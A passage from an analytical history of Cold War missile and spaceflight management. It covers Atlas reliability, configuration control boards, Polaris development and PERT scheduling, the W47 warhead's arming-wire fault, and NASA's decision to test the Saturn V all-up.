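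Simple arithmetic supports the museum's view. By the end of October 1959 the Air Force had three Atlas missiles at Vandenberg, though Cleary reports that only one was on alert. If each missile had a 50 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one would work was 50 percent with one missile ready and 87.5 percent (1 − 0.5³) with all three ready. A single warhead had the force of about 1.4 million tons of TNT, enough to destroy the center of a large city. Soviet leaders considering an attack would have had to take that risk seriously, even if they doubted that every missile would arrive.

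Planners could also make up for poor reliability by buying more missiles. Weaver asked whether the Air Force was buying twice as many as it would need if they all worked. Major General Bruce Holloway, the director of operational requirements, answered that the Air Force had considered reliability in setting the size of the force, along with the share of missiles that crews could keep on alert and the expected losses from an enemy attack.

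But, as with using Atlas and Titan as backups for each other, this arithmetic holds only if failures are independent, and the launches of autumn 1960 give some reason to doubt that they were. Missiles of the same model shared parts, manuals and training, so one faulty procedure or weak connector might have stopped many at once. Strategic Air Command's "zero" amounts to a claim that the missiles would have failed together. Missiles also had to survive long enough to launch. The first Atlas missiles stood in the open and took about 15 minutes to fire, and Holloway said planners expected to lose many of the unprotected ones.

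Deterrence also depended on what Soviet leaders believed, which these American figures don't show. Censors cut the worst numbers from the published hearing, but anyone could have learned that missiles were blowing up in Florida and California. Bombers were on alert throughout, so we can't know whether Atlas prevented anything that the bombers alone would not have.

Atlas was therefore probably a better deterrent than weapon in its first two years. It could frighten an enemy even with half its missiles defective, as long as nobody had to fire them. Terhune's objection still matters, because American officials were also relying on the missiles. Going by the figure given to Congress, they would have expected about 18 warheads from the 22 missiles ready in May 1961, whereas Bradley's estimate implied 11.

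## How configuration control brought the changes into order

Unrecorded fixes on the launch pad caused failures of their own. Johnson reports that engineers traced a number of test failures to missiles that no longer matched their drawings.

An unrecorded fix can do harm even when it works. Suppose a technician replaces a sticking valve with one that opens faster. An engineer elsewhere, working from the drawing, sets the timing of the next valve in the sequence to suit the old one. If the missile explodes, the investigators will be studying drawings that show the wrong valve. Even if it flies, nobody has told the factory about the change, so the next missile will still arrive with a sticking valve.

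The remedy was configuration control, a formal system for approving and recording every change so that the hardware matches the approved design. Schriever's officers developed it with Space Technology Laboratories, the new name for Ramo-Wooldridge's missile division. At first the system only linked drawings to hardware. But a change often affected how people built or launched the missile, so the system soon covered specifications, factory processes and launch procedures too.

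### Following one change

In outline, the procedure went like this:

1. Engineers settle a design and number every drawing, specification and part in it. This numbered set is the baseline.
2. Anyone who wants to depart from the baseline files a written change request.
3. Every group whose work the change might affect reviews the request, including the people who build, test and launch the missile.
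4. The engineers estimate what the change will cost and how long it will delay the program.
5. A board with members from all these groups approves or rejects the request.
6. If the board approves, the engineers revise the baseline and record which missiles have the change.

Aircraft engineers already required a formal request for any change to a frozen design. Configuration control added a board that included everyone affected by a change, and a record that tracked each piece of hardware.

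Johnson gives the example of a power engineer who has to raise a supply from 5 volts to 7. Every component that draws on that supply must then change too. A simple resistor, for instance, gives off (7/5)² = 1.96 times as much heat at 7 volts as at 5, because heat rises with the square of the voltage. The replies below are invented examples of what a review might find.

| Who reviews it | What 7 volts would do | Cost | Time |
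|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance engineers | Overheat circuits, which need new parts and new tests | $60,000 | 6 weeks |
| Flight measurement engineers | Shift the sensor readings, which need recalibrating | $10,000 | 2 weeks |
| Ground equipment makers | Make 12 test sets obsolete | $50,000 | 5 weeks |
| Training staff | Make crews mistake the correct voltage for a fault | $5,000 | 3 weeks |
| Factory | Require a retrofit of 10 finished missiles | $75,000 | 8 weeks |

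The power engineer may have been thinking only of a new power supply for $20,000, but the whole change costs $220,000 and takes at least eight weeks, even if all the groups can work at once. So the board might ask whether a small converter beside the one part that needs 7 volts would do instead. If it approves the change anyway, it has to decide which missile will be the first built with the new supply. Missile 11 and later missiles might leave the factory with it, while the first ten are retrofitted later. Until all ten are retrofitted, the crews need to know which manual goes with which missile.

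The cost estimates became part of the system sometime between 1958 and 1960, though Johnson can't establish whether Boeing or the Air Force thought of them first. Managers rejected any change for which an engineer gave no estimate, and by the early 1960s the military required estimates for every change. The government committed itself to paying for any change a board approved, and contractors paid for changes they made without approval. That dealt with the problem of 1956, when purchasing officers had found that companies' work no longer matched their contracts. Managers could also hold engineers to their estimates.

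### From Boeing's aircraft to Apollo

Boeing brought the method to Minuteman when it became the contractor for assembling and testing the missile. In its aircraft programs, Boeing already numbered every item it delivered, kept formal records of technical requirements, and had a change board to make sure every affected department reviewed each change and set aside the resources to carry it out. Boeing gave the method little emphasis in its 1958 proposal, but the Air Force soon saw its importance and made it a separate discipline with its own staff.

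Colonel Samuel Phillips, an electrical engineer who had flown fighters in the war, took over Minuteman in 1959 and pushed hard for the method. The Air Force adopted it for the program that autumn, more than a year before the first Minuteman flew with all its stages live. Atlas got it much later. The Atlas configuration control board began with missile 33D, which flew on 29 September 1960, over three years after the first Atlas and a year after the Air Force had declared Atlas operational. The Air Force was in effect adding record-keeping late, just as it was retrofitting hardware. It issued its first general rules on the subject in 1962.

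NASA turned to the Air Force because its own costs were out of control. Landis's *50 Years After the Eagle Landed* reports that the contract for the Mercury capsule, which carried the first American astronauts, had grown from $19 million to $143 million. George Mueller, who had come from Space Technology Laboratories to run human spaceflight at NASA, asked for Phillips. Phillips arrived in early 1964, became Apollo's program director later that year, and requested Air Force officers for 55 posts, mostly in project control and configuration management.

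He expected NASA's engineers to resist, because the system made them set firm requirements. His manual of May 1964 told each NASA center to set up a board. *Moonport*, a history of the Apollo launch facilities, reports that the Kennedy Space Center in Florida had trouble fitting the system to a program already under way, and did not announce plans to adopt it until September 1965. After that, when a Kennedy board received a proposed change, it sent a "request for impact" around the center, asking whether the change would disrupt anyone's work, what it would cost and when the operating crews needed it.

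The paperwork itself could become a problem. By 1968 Kennedy had a worrying backlog of unapproved documents on how the parts of the rocket, spacecraft and launch site fitted together. Boeing investigated and found that the documents contained irrelevant material and that the complicated processing wasted time. Kennedy spent about six months overhauling its procedures and cleared the backlog before the first Apollo crew flew in October.

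The spacecraft had its own board, in Houston. Low, who managed the spacecraft program, reports in *What Made Apollo a Success?* that the board met 90 times between June 1967 and July 1969, or about once every eight days. It considered 1,697 changes, approved 1,341 and rejected 356, or 21 percent. That rate understates how many changes were turned down, because Low explains that reviewers had already weeded out those that weren't essential to flight safety. The board examined a piece of plastic for the astronauts' ballpoint pens in as much technical detail as a new hatch. Low reasoned that any change, however simple, voids earlier test and flight experience and may have effects that the engineers did not foresee.

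Low also favored simple connections between complicated machines, because they meant fewer reviews. Only about 100 wires joined the spacecraft to the Saturn rocket, so one person could understand all the effects of a change on either side. He guessed that ten times as many wires would have taken a hundred times as many people to manage.

None of this prevented the worst accident of the program. On 27 January 1967, nearly three years after Phillips issued his manual, a fire during a ground test killed the astronauts Gus Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee in their capsule. Landis lists the causes as faulty wiring, an all-oxygen atmosphere whose dangers NASA had underestimated, and a design that kept the crew from getting out quickly. Congress found no fault with Phillips's management system. That may be fair, but the fire shows a limit of configuration control. It helps ensure that a spacecraft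 matches its approved design, including any flaws in that design, such as a dangerous atmosphere or a hatch that opens too slowly.

### Minuteman's record

Johnson writes that Minuteman came in "at cost and on schedule", and Landis agrees that Phillips kept it on schedule and within its predicted cost. This would be remarkable for any large weapon, especially one that went from program start to operational use in about four years. But neither gives the budgets or dates behind the claim, and both wrote for Air Force history offices.

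How predictable a program looks also depends on which estimate it is compared with. Each time a change board approves a change, it approves a new cost and completion date, so a program can stay close to its latest estimate while drifting away from its first. Johnson's *The Secret of Apollo* describes the typical result of the new methods as a reliable product whose cost was "high but predictable". Making costs predictable in this sense was a more modest achievement than holding to the first estimate, but it was still useful after Atlas.

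### What made the rockets more reliable?

Minuteman was much more reliable than the liquid-fueled missiles. Atlas, Titan and Thor-Delta (a space rocket built from the Thor missile) also improved, and Johnson reports that all three exceeded 90 percent reliability from the mid-1960s through the 1990s. His figure is for their use as satellite launchers, which didn't have to stand on alert for months and then fire within minutes, so it is little evidence of how the old missiles would have performed in a war.

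He gives much of the credit to configuration control and the testing and inspection that came with it, but several other things changed in the same years.

Solid fuel is the most obvious other explanation for Minuteman's success. A solid-fuel missile has no turbopumps to break, no propellant lines to leak and no liquid oxygen to load. Johnson credits both the fuel and the management, and he has no way to separate their effects. But solid fuel can't explain why Atlas and Titan improved, since both still burned liquid propellants.

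Their engineers had more practice. Atlas's success rate nearly doubled between its first series and the D series, and its control board began only partway through the D series. So fixing faults flight by flight raised reliability a good deal before anyone properly controlled the changes. But engineers can apply the lessons of one flight to the next missile only if they have records of how the two missiles differ.

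Better parts probably mattered more than the boards did. Random part failures were the largest single cause of the Atlas D's losses, and a board that reviews changes would not have caught those. Low thought that testing was the single most important factor in the reliability of the Apollo spacecraft. Before installing components that were otherwise ready to fly, technicians shook them and ran them hot and cold. About 5 percent failed the shaking, and 10.3 percent failed the temperature test. If 5 percent of parts are bad and a spacecraft depends on 50 of them, the chance that all 50 are good is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. (The real odds would have been better, because Apollo carried spares for many systems and not every weak part would have failed in flight.)

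Inspection caught faults that would never appear in a change request, such as objects left inside a stage. According to *The Program Management Concept*, von Braun's engineers were taking apart every Saturn second stage that North American delivered, which nearly stopped production. NASA's administrator, James Webb, told them to trust American industry. At a meeting to settle the matter, one of the engineers showed Webb a rag and said it was the sort of thing they found inside.

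Training is the hardest of these explanations to separate from configuration control. Human error also caused some of the Atlas D failures, and a few of those errors may have been the unrecorded changes that the boards were meant to stop. Golden Ram began within months of missile 33D's flight, so the crews and the control of changes improved at the same time. To estimate how many failures the boards prevented, one would need to know how many came from missiles that differed from their drawings, and Johnson doesn't give that figure.

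Europa, a European rocket of the 1960s, provides a rough comparison. Several governments shared the work, with Britain building the first stage, France the second and West Germany the third. The organization in charge could not award contracts or direct the engineering, and it adopted American management methods only haphazardly. The British stage flew well by itself, but every attempt to fly combined stages failed. Johnson blames all but one of those failures on interfaces, the places where one group's equipment meets another's. When the German and Italian teams first tried to join their sections, the connecting rings had different diameters.

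A change board with any power would probably have caught the rings. But Europa also lacked a manager with authority over the whole rocket, and its builders had less experience than the Americans, so its failures are better evidence for the need for coordination in general than for configuration control. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which built NASA's planetary probes, is a more encouraging case. NASA's *ASK Bookshelf*, in a review of Johnson's book, says that the laboratory learned from its mistakes on the Ranger and Surveyor probes that it needed better control of changes, and went on to succeed with Mariner. The laboratory also learned other lessons from those mistakes, including that it needed stronger project management.

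So configuration control probably contributed less to the gain in reliability than better parts, more testing and practice did, though it kept people from accidentally undoing those gains. The case that it improved cost prediction is stronger, since solid fuel and trained crews don't help a manager estimate what a change will cost.

### Checks removed and checks added

Schriever had gained speed partly by getting rid of reviews, but Johnson argues that this also removed many of the checks Schriever's organization needed to coordinate the engineering and control the budget. Failures and cost overruns followed, and the organization had to build new checks, which Johnson sees as ironic. The space race produced what he calls a "bureaucracy for innovation", which few people had expected and fewer had wanted.

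He is right about the sequence, but the new checks were quite different from many of the old ones. The officials whom the Gillette procedures cut out mainly reviewed budgets and buildings, and would never have noticed a swapped valve in Florida. The Air Force's aircraft engineers at Wright Field in Ohio might have, because under the older system they reviewed specifications, designs, hardware and tests at every phase. Schriever largely bypassed these engineers too, and that did more harm than cutting out the officials. The change boards restored some of the engineers' reviews, using people who worked on the missile and would have to deal with the consequences of a bad decision.

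Concurrency did not require the Air Force to wait for the explosions before setting up a change board. Boeing was using its change board on aircraft by 1958, but Atlas flew for about two more years without one. Atlas needed one more than most aircraft did, because a single change could affect the factory, the test pads and the bases at once.

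## Polaris: a reduced first version, later upgrades and the PERT schedule

The Navy designed the Polaris missile and its submarine at the same time, along with the launch tubes, the missile's guidance and the submarine's navigation system. A change to the missile could affect the submarine, and a shipyard can't easily widen a launch tube after building a hull around it, so the Navy had even more reason than the Air Force to settle the main dimensions early.

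The Special Projects Office ran the program. The Navy set it up in November 1955 under Rear Admiral William Raborn, shortly after Defense Secretary Wilson authorized missiles with a range of about 1,500 nautical miles. Watson, in *The Origin of the APL Strategic Systems Department* (1998), explains that the Navy could take part only by joining another service's program, so it joined the Army's work on Jupiter. The Army would build the missile, and Raborn's office would work out how to carry and launch it from a merchant ship, and later from a submarine. (Watson was writing for the journal of the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, which advised the Navy on Polaris, and he gives the laboratory generous credit.)

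### A warhead that did not exist

Jupiter was a poor missile for a ship. Like Atlas, it burned liquid oxygen, which was even harder to manage in a submarine. Raborn wanted a solid-fuel missile that would always be ready, "like a cartridge in a gun".

In January 1956 his office asked Lockheed and Aerojet for ideas, and they proposed a solid-fuel version called Jupiter-S. It still had to lift Jupiter's heavy warhead, and the solid fuel of the time was weak, so it would have weighed 162,000 pounds, about 50% more than Jupiter. Watson calls the design impractical, but it led the Defense Department to let the Navy study solid fuel.

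That summer the Navy held a study of antisubmarine warfare at Nobska Point, Massachusetts. The participants learned that weapon designers expected to make powerful warheads far smaller and lighter. With such a warhead, a missile could weigh about 28,000 pounds, less than a fifth of the weight of Jupiter-S, and one submarine could carry sixteen.

On 8 December 1956 Wilson let the Navy leave Jupiter and concentrate on the small missile, which Raborn named Polaris. A steering group aimed to settle the missile's main dimensions by March 1957, so that the designers of each part would know how much space and weight they had. The laboratory at Livermore, California, did not finish the W47 warhead until 1960.

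The Navy had therefore sized its missile, and soon its submarines, for a warhead that did not yet exist. If the W47 had turned out much heavier than forecast, Polaris would have lost range, and a larger missile might not have fitted the submarines' launch tubes. The Air Force had made a similar bet on Atlas. The country was better protected than the Navy against a heavy warhead, because the Army and the Air Force went on developing Jupiter and Thor, which could carry heavier ones. The finished W47 weighed about 720 pounds, close enough to the forecast for the missile's design, and had the force of about 600,000 tons of TNT.

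### A shorter range and a borrowed hull

The Navy originally planned two versions of Polaris. The first was an interim missile, mainly for testing the technology. It would fly 1,200 nautical miles, and a submarine would have to surface to fire it. The second was the intended weapon, with the full 1,500-mile range and the ability to launch underwater.

After Sputnik, the Navy decided to field the interim missile as a weapon, the A-1, accepting its shorter range but adding underwater launch. The second version became the A-2, and the Navy added a longer-range A-3.

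| Version | Range in nautical miles | Original date | Date after Sputnik | First patrol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-1 | 1,200 | January 1963 | June 1961 | November 1960 |
| A-2 | 1,500 | January 1965 | April 1962 | June 1962 |
| A-3 | 2,500 | Not yet planned | Mid-1964 | September 1964 |

The planned dates come from Watson, who describes the change after Sputnik as a gain of two years for the A-1 and 18 months for the A-2. His own dates give gains of about 19 months and 33 months. He may have been counting from an intermediate plan.

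The A-1 was a usable weapon, but its range was 300 miles shorter than the A-2's, which left the submarines considerably more exposed. Suppose a target lies 900 nautical miles inland from a straight coast. A submarine with a 1,200-mile missile can reach it from about 330,000 square nautical miles of sea. A 1,500-mile missile raises that to about 1 million, and a 2,500-mile missile to about 5.4 million. In this example, the A-2's extra 25 percent of range roughly triples the area that an enemy has to search.

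A new class of submarine would have taken too long, so the Navy converted an attack submarine already under construction, the *Scorpion*. The Electric Boat yard in Connecticut had laid its keel in November 1957. The Navy ordered the change at the end of that year, about nine months before the first Polaris test vehicle flew. The builders inserted a section about 130 feet long with sixteen launch tubes, and the Navy renamed the vessel *George Washington*. The reactor, the engines and much of the hull came from an existing design, so the missile section was the main new part.

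That test vehicle failed in September 1958, and so did the next four. The sixth flew successfully in April 1959, less than two months before the *George Washington* was launched. If the failures had continued for another year or two, the Navy would have had a finished submarine and no missiles for it. It could have kept the submarine for a later missile if that missile fitted the tubes.

On 20 July 1960 the *George Washington*, submerged off Cape Canaveral, successfully fired two A-1 missiles. Compressed air pushed each missile out of its tube and through the surface, where its first stage lit. The submarine left on the first patrol less than four months later, on 15 November, with sixteen armed missiles.

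The Navy accepted a shorter range for the A-1, which went to sea 19 months before the A-2. By the time the A-2 arrived, the Navy had five submarines with 80 A-1 missiles. The A-1 had a short life, however. The Navy retired the last ones in 1965 and refitted those submarines with the A-3. There is no sign that the A-1 delayed the full-range missile, which reached the fleet two and a half years before its original date. But money and priority rose sharply after Sputnik, so we can't tell from these dates how much of the gain came from splitting the work into versions.

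### Changing one stage at a time

In July 1957 a panel of outside experts told Raborn's office that the interim missile was on track but the full-range one was much less certain, because it needed a more energetic propellant than any that existed. The new propellant would burn hotter, which might damage the nozzles, and it might burn unevenly or explode. The panel warned that such faults might not appear until late in the flight tests, and recommended a competing family of propellants as a backup.

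One problem it had expected was steering. The A-1 steered with jetevators, metal rings that swung into the exhaust to deflect it. Adding powdered aluminum to the fuel increased thrust, but the hotter exhaust cracked the rings, and aluminum oxide built up on them until they jammed. Engineers modified the rings to work well enough with the A-1's fuel, but they thought the risk was too high with the stronger fuel.

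The solution came from the backup work. The Hercules Powder Company had a different propellant and a light motor case of wound glass fiber, and two engineers at the Applied Physics Laboratory designed a nozzle that steered by rotating, which left nothing in the exhaust to jam. The Navy began supporting this alternative in June 1958 and adopted it early in 1959 for the A-2's second stage.

For the A-2's first stage, engineers kept the A-1's fuel and jetevators and made the motor 30 inches longer, which Watson says was "to avoid too many radical changes at one time". They put the new technology in the second stage because weight saved there adds more range. A missile drops the first stage's empty case early in the flight, but has to accelerate the second stage's case all the way. The A-2 made its first successful flight on 10 November 1960, five days before the A-1 went on patrol, and covered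 more than 1,400 nautical miles.

Some of the underlying science was also unfinished. A solid-fuel motor can develop pressure waves that make it burn violently, and Levering Smith, the office's technical director, later recalled that in 1957 nobody understood the physics well enough to deal with the problem. A research panel worked on it from 1957 to 1964 and produced a practical test for whether a propellant was prone to this kind of burning. By then the Navy had kept solid-fuel missiles at sea for more than three years. Engineers could test a particular motor and see that it burned steadily, but until the theory improved, they had less basis for predicting how a new fuel or a larger motor would behave.

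### Checking the missiles at sea

A submarine's crew has to calculate its position, whereas the position of a missile base on land is known exactly. If the crew's estimate is two miles out, the missile starts from the wrong place and will land about two miles from its target, however good its guidance. *George Washington* carried instruments that tracked its movements from a known starting point, but their errors grew with time.

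In March 1958 Frank McClure of the Applied Physics Laboratory realized that a submarine could correct those errors using a satellite's radio signal. The signal's frequency is higher when the satellite is approaching and lower when it is moving away. A crew that knows the satellite's orbit can calculate the submarine's position from how the frequency changes. The Navy developed the idea into the Transit navigation system, but the first patrols sailed before it was ready.

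Once they had, people in the Defense Department began asking whether the submarines knew their positions well enough. The laboratory had expected to finish its work after the first five submarines, but Smith then had it set up a program to check the submarines on patrol. It carried out the first check in November 1962, two years after the first patrol. Polaris was therefore operational before anyone had independently shown how accurately it could perform on patrol.

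The Navy eventually tested its deployed missiles more systematically than Strategic Air Command had tested the early Atlas. Each submarine first fired a test missile off Cape Canaveral, which checked the crew and procedures as well as the hardware. Later the Navy picked submarines at random from the fleet, converted several of their missiles for testing and had the crews fire them under conditions as close as possible to war. Because the selection was random, nobody could prepare a particularly good missile for the test. The Navy also sent test messages that required crews to go through a launch without firing.

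### How PERT worked

Raborn's office had to track many interdependent tasks. At its weekly briefings, charts described each part of the program as in "good shape" or having a "minor weakness". The Special Projects Office's *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1* (1958) says that under this system, contractors and the Navy understood the same milestone differently, and nobody could see whether a small delay in one place would cause a serious one elsewhere.

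In January 1958 the office, Lockheed and the consultants Booz, Allen & Hamilton began work on a replacement. They called it PERT, which later stood for Program Evaluation and Review Technique.

PERT treats a program as a network of events and activities. An event happens at a definite moment, such as the arrival of the first test missile at the Cape. An activity is the work between two events, and it can't start until the event before it has happened. The Special Projects Office's *PERT Instruction Manual and Systems and Procedures for the Program Evaluation System* tells staff to avoid vague words such as "finalize" and "freeze" when naming events. It also advises them to leave dates off the chart while collecting estimates, because an engineer who can see the deadline may adjust the estimate to fit.

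The engineers in charge gave three estimates for each activity: an optimistic time *a*, a most likely time *m* and a pessimistic time *b*. From these the analysts calculated

mean = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

variance = ((*b* − *a*) / 6)²

The mean, or expected time, gives the most likely estimate four times the weight of either extreme. The variance measures uncertainty, and its square root, the standard deviation, expresses that uncertainty in weeks. The formulas for the mean and variance are approximations that suit a distribution with a single peak.

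Here is a small invented network, with times in weeks.

| Activity | Starts after | *a* | *m* | *b* | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build motor | – | 10 | 14 | 24 | 15 | 5.44 |
| Test motor | Build motor | 4 | 5 | 12 | 6 | 1.78 |
| Build guidance | – | 12 | 16 | 20 | 16 | 1.78 |
| Test guidance | Build guidance | 2 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 1.78 |
| Assemble missile | Both tests | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0.11 |

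The motor should be ready after 15 + 6 = 21 weeks and the guidance after 16 + 4 = 20. Assembly needs both, so it should start in week 21 and finish in week 25. The motor's activities and the assembly form the critical path, the longest route through the network, and any delay on it delays the missile. The guidance has one week of slack, so it can slip that long without affecting the end date.

To find the chance of meeting a deadline, the analysts added up the variances along the critical path. Here the variances total 7.33, which gives a standard deviation of 2.7 weeks. If the finishing date follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the chance of finishing is 50 percent by week 25 and 77 percent by week 27.

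A manager who had added up the most likely times would have promised the missile in week 23. Under PERT, that date had only a 23 percent chance, because the pessimistic estimates lie further from the most likely ones than the optimistic estimates do. In the office's own example, the final event was scheduled for week 82, but the analysts expected it in week 92 and put the chance of meeting the schedule at 5 percent.

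The real networks were much larger, and the office thought the whole program might need more than 5,000 events. It used a Navy computer that could process 10,000 activity times in less than half an hour. Contractors reported every two weeks and revised their estimates for the critical path every month. Managers could also ask how the dates would change if they halved a part's planned performance or spent five times as much on it. The Navy had made that kind of trade when it accepted a shorter range for the A-1, before PERT was in use.

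### Where paths merge

PERT's probabilities were too optimistic wherever two paths met. Suppose two teams each have an independent 50 percent chance of finishing by Friday, and the next job can't start until both are done. The chance that it starts on time is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent. One team finishing early doesn't help, because the next job still has to wait for the other.

The PERT analysts kept only the longest path into each event. In the missile example, that gives assembly a 50 percent chance of starting by week 21. But the guidance has only about a 70 percent chance of being ready by then. If the two paths are independent, the chance that both are ready is 0.5 × 0.7, or 35 percent, and the average starting date is nearly a week later than the PERT estimate.

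Ignoring the shorter path causes almost no error when it is much shorter. At one event in the office's example, one path takes 85 weeks and the other 58, so the 58-week path would almost never cause a delay. The error grows when several paths have similar lengths, as they tend to when managers push everybody toward the same deadline. It is smaller if the same cause, such as a strike, delays several paths together.

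The office's rules for setting dates made this worse. The Special Projects Office report of 1958 suggested that a final date that looked unrealistic be moved to one with a 25 to 50 percent chance of being met. The manual described a probability of about 0.5 as good. Where several paths merged, the real chance would be lower, so managers using these rules should have expected to miss many of their dates.

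PERT also covered only work that somebody had foreseen. If nobody anticipated a fault, the chart had no activity for fixing it, and the pessimistic estimate included no time for it. *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation*, the article that introduced PERT to operations researchers, discussed the model's limitations and the difficulties of putting it into practice, but these attracted less attention than the missile's success.

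### Did PERT help?

PERT spread quickly through government and industry, largely because of its association with Polaris. In *The Polaris System Development*, the political scientist Harvey Sapolsky (1972) concluded that PERT had served as much to protect the program from outside interference as to manage it. He wrote elsewhere that PERT had nothing directly to do with the missile's technical success, and that Raborn's office encouraged people to believe otherwise. The office's technical managers resisted PERT until they realized that Raborn mainly wanted to be seen using it.

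The dates support him. Before the PERT team first met, the Navy had chosen solid fuel, bet on a light warhead and begun to settle the missile's size. The decision to convert an attack submarine came a few weeks before that meeting. The team did not finish designing the method until July 1958. PERT might still have helped with the two years of detailed work that followed, but it came too late to affect the choices that made an early patrol possible.

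In *PERT, Polaris, and the realities of project execution*, Engwall (2012) largely agrees with Sapolsky and criticizes researchers for ignoring him. But he also describes how planning techniques can be useful even when their forecasts aren't. They give people from different organizations something in common to coordinate around, win outsiders' trust, and make an uncertain future seem manageable.

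Protection from interference may have helped Polaris considerably. If an impressive chart kept officials in Washington from demanding reviews, Smith's engineers had more time for the missile. Schriever's office had used the word "concurrency" in much the same way. But such a chart would have protected a badly run program equally well, so an outsider could learn little from it about how well Polaris was run.

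### The W47's hidden fault

A PERT chart would also have shown a warhead as finished on delivery, regardless of what happened to it in storage. The W47 warhead developed a serious fault only after it had gone to sea on the submarines.

A hydrogen warhead has a trigger, called the primary, in which ordinary explosive crushes a core of plutonium. Designers want the primary to be "one-point safe", meaning that an accident that sets off the explosive at a single point won't cause a significant nuclear explosion. The W47's primary was not one-point safe. In a test shortly before the United States suspended nuclear testing in 1958, it produced an explosion equal to about 100 tons of TNT. The designers then had to finish the warhead without the tests they needed to fix the problem.

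They used a mechanical device instead. A wire of boron and cadmium, which absorb neutrons, filled the hollow core and kept a nuclear reaction from building up. When the crew armed the warhead, a small motor pulled the wire out. *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture, and the Role of Nuclear Testing* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987) says that such devices had already worked in other weapons and that the designers had every confidence in this one.

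But the mechanism corroded. The wire grew brittle in storage and could break or jam on its way out, and a warhead with the wire still inside was a dud. When inspectors tested the mechanism on a sample of warheads, it failed to finish arming in many of them. They concluded that a large fraction of all W47s would be duds, and that the number was rising as the warheads aged.

Miller and colleagues don't say what percentage of the warheads would have failed, but other estimates run from 50 to 75 percent. The higher figure usually refers to the more powerful of the two W47 models in 1966, and its origin is hard to trace. At those rates, a submarine with sixteen missiles would have delivered between four and eight working warheads, even if every missile had flown perfectly. It is also unclear when the fault was discovered. If the 1966 figure is right, the fault had up to six years to develop after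 the first patrol.

The Navy's test launches couldn't have revealed the defect in the W47 warhead, because a missile converted for testing doesn't carry a live warhead. The one exception was on 6 May 1962, when the submarine *Ethan Allen* fired an A-2 with a live W47 in the Pacific, and the warhead exploded with its full design force. Critics pointed out that technicians had modified that warhead beforehand, so it may not have resembled the ones on patrol. Even if half of all W47s had been duds by then, a single test would have had a 50% chance of succeeding.

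Inspecting new warheads would have been just as misleading. If, for example, 2 percent were faulty in their first year and 50 percent in their fifth, inspectors who checked ten would have an 82 percent chance of finding nothing wrong in the first year (0.98¹⁰) and about a one-in-a-thousand chance in the fifth. Catching such a fault required continuing to check the warheads as they aged, or finding a reliable way to age them faster.

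Concurrency seems to have been only partly to blame. The ban on testing was a political decision that would have affected a slower program too. But a slower program could have waited until tests resumed in 1961 and then developed a safe primary, as Livermore eventually did. The Navy wanted missiles at sea in 1960. Waiting would have avoided this particular mechanism, but not every fault that takes years to appear.

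Miller and colleagues worked for Livermore, which designed the W47, and were arguing that Congress should let nuclear tests continue. The wire is an awkward example for their argument, since inspectors found the fault without a nuclear explosion. However, Livermore did need a nuclear test for the repair, to make sure the warhead worked after it replaced the primary with another that was one-point safe without any wire.

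Maintenance crews also found corrosion in the W47's nuclear material, and the Navy withdrew the warheads that were too corroded. The warhead needed another redesign after a nuclear test showed that radiation from Soviet defensive missiles might disable the primary. From 1964 the A-3 carried a different warhead, so the newest submarines no longer depended on the W47. The A-2s kept it until 1974.

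## Apollo and the decision to test the whole rocket at once

The Polaris engineers tried not to put too many radical changes into one missile. Wernher von Braun's V-2 team, by then at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, had a similar rule for flight tests. In the autumn of 1963 NASA dropped that rule for the Saturn V, its Moon rocket, and chose all-up testing, which means flying the complete vehicle, with every stage live, from the first test. The Atlas planners had considered all-up testing in 1954 and rejected it for a missile about one twenty-fifth as heavy.

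### One change at a time

Von Braun recalled in *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* that old rocketeers had "learned the hard way" not to make more than one major change between flights. They first flew a new rocket with a live first stage and ballast in place of the upper stages, then added a live second stage once the first had flown successfully. The Saturn I, the Saturn V's smaller predecessor, made its first four flights with only the first stage live, and all four succeeded. Robert Seamans, NASA's former associate administrator, writes in his memoir *Project Apollo* that by 1963 reporters were asking why the agency was paying to put Florida sand and water into space.

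Marshall planned to test the Saturn V the same way. The first flight, in March 1966, would have a live first stage and two dummy stages, and the second, that July, would have two live stages, according to *Stages to Saturn* (2023), NASA's history of the rockets. Von Braun thought that nobody would dare launch a crew before at least ten flights without one, and that perhaps the seventeenth flight would land on the Moon. The method suited Marshall, whose laboratories wanted to control every phase of a project from design to launch, according to *The Center in the Saturn Years*.

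### Mueller's order

George Mueller, a veteran of the Air Force's missile programs, took charge of NASA's human spaceflight that September. He had two experienced NASA engineers, John Disher and Del Tischler, check whether NASA could still meet President Kennedy's deadline of landing on the Moon by the end of the decade. After two weeks, they told him to expect a landing in late 1971 and said that landing before 1970 would require taking an unacceptable risk. Seamans privately told Mueller to suppress the review and asked for a new program "with an acceptable outcome".

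In *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule*, an order dated 31 October, Mueller (1963) told the NASA centers to fly the first Saturn V with all its stages live and a complete spacecraft on top. He told planners to assume two successful flights before the first crew, so the third rocket could carry people. But the official schedule put the first crew on the seventh rocket, leaving four spare flights, because Mueller wanted dates that NASA had a good chance of meeting or beating.

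Money was another reason, because Congress was cutting NASA's budget request from $5.7 billion to $5.1 billion. (NASA's Saturn history also points to the pressure on President Johnson to hold down spending, but Johnson took office three weeks after the order.)

Mueller mainly argued that step-by-step flights use up time and rockets on configurations that will never fly again. He told Klesius (2011), in *A&S Interview*, that testing stage by stage means having to "design a new vehicle" for each added stage. Von Braun came to see the strength of this argument. Water weighs about fourteen times as much as the same volume of liquid hydrogen, the fuel in the upper stages, so a rocket with water ballast would be much shorter than the real one and would bend and move through the air differently. If engineers filled the dummy tanks with hydrogen instead, they might as well burn it. Von Braun's deputy,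 Eberhard Rees, pointed out that crews would also have to rebuild parts of the launch site for every version.

Mueller also thought the old method tested the least reliable stages last. He told Bergen (1998), in an interview for NASA's oral history project, that engineers spend more time on the first stage than on the second, so the second is more likely to fail.

An invented example shows how many flights all-up testing could save. Suppose each of three stages has a 20 percent chance of hiding a fault that appears the first time it flies and that engineers can then fix. Stage-by-stage testing takes three flights plus a repeat for each fault, an average of 3 + (3 × 0.2) = 3.6 flights before the complete rocket works. All-up testing takes one flight plus a repeat for each fault, an average of 1 + (3 × 0.2) = 1.6. In this example, all-up testing saves two flights no matter how likely the faults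 are.

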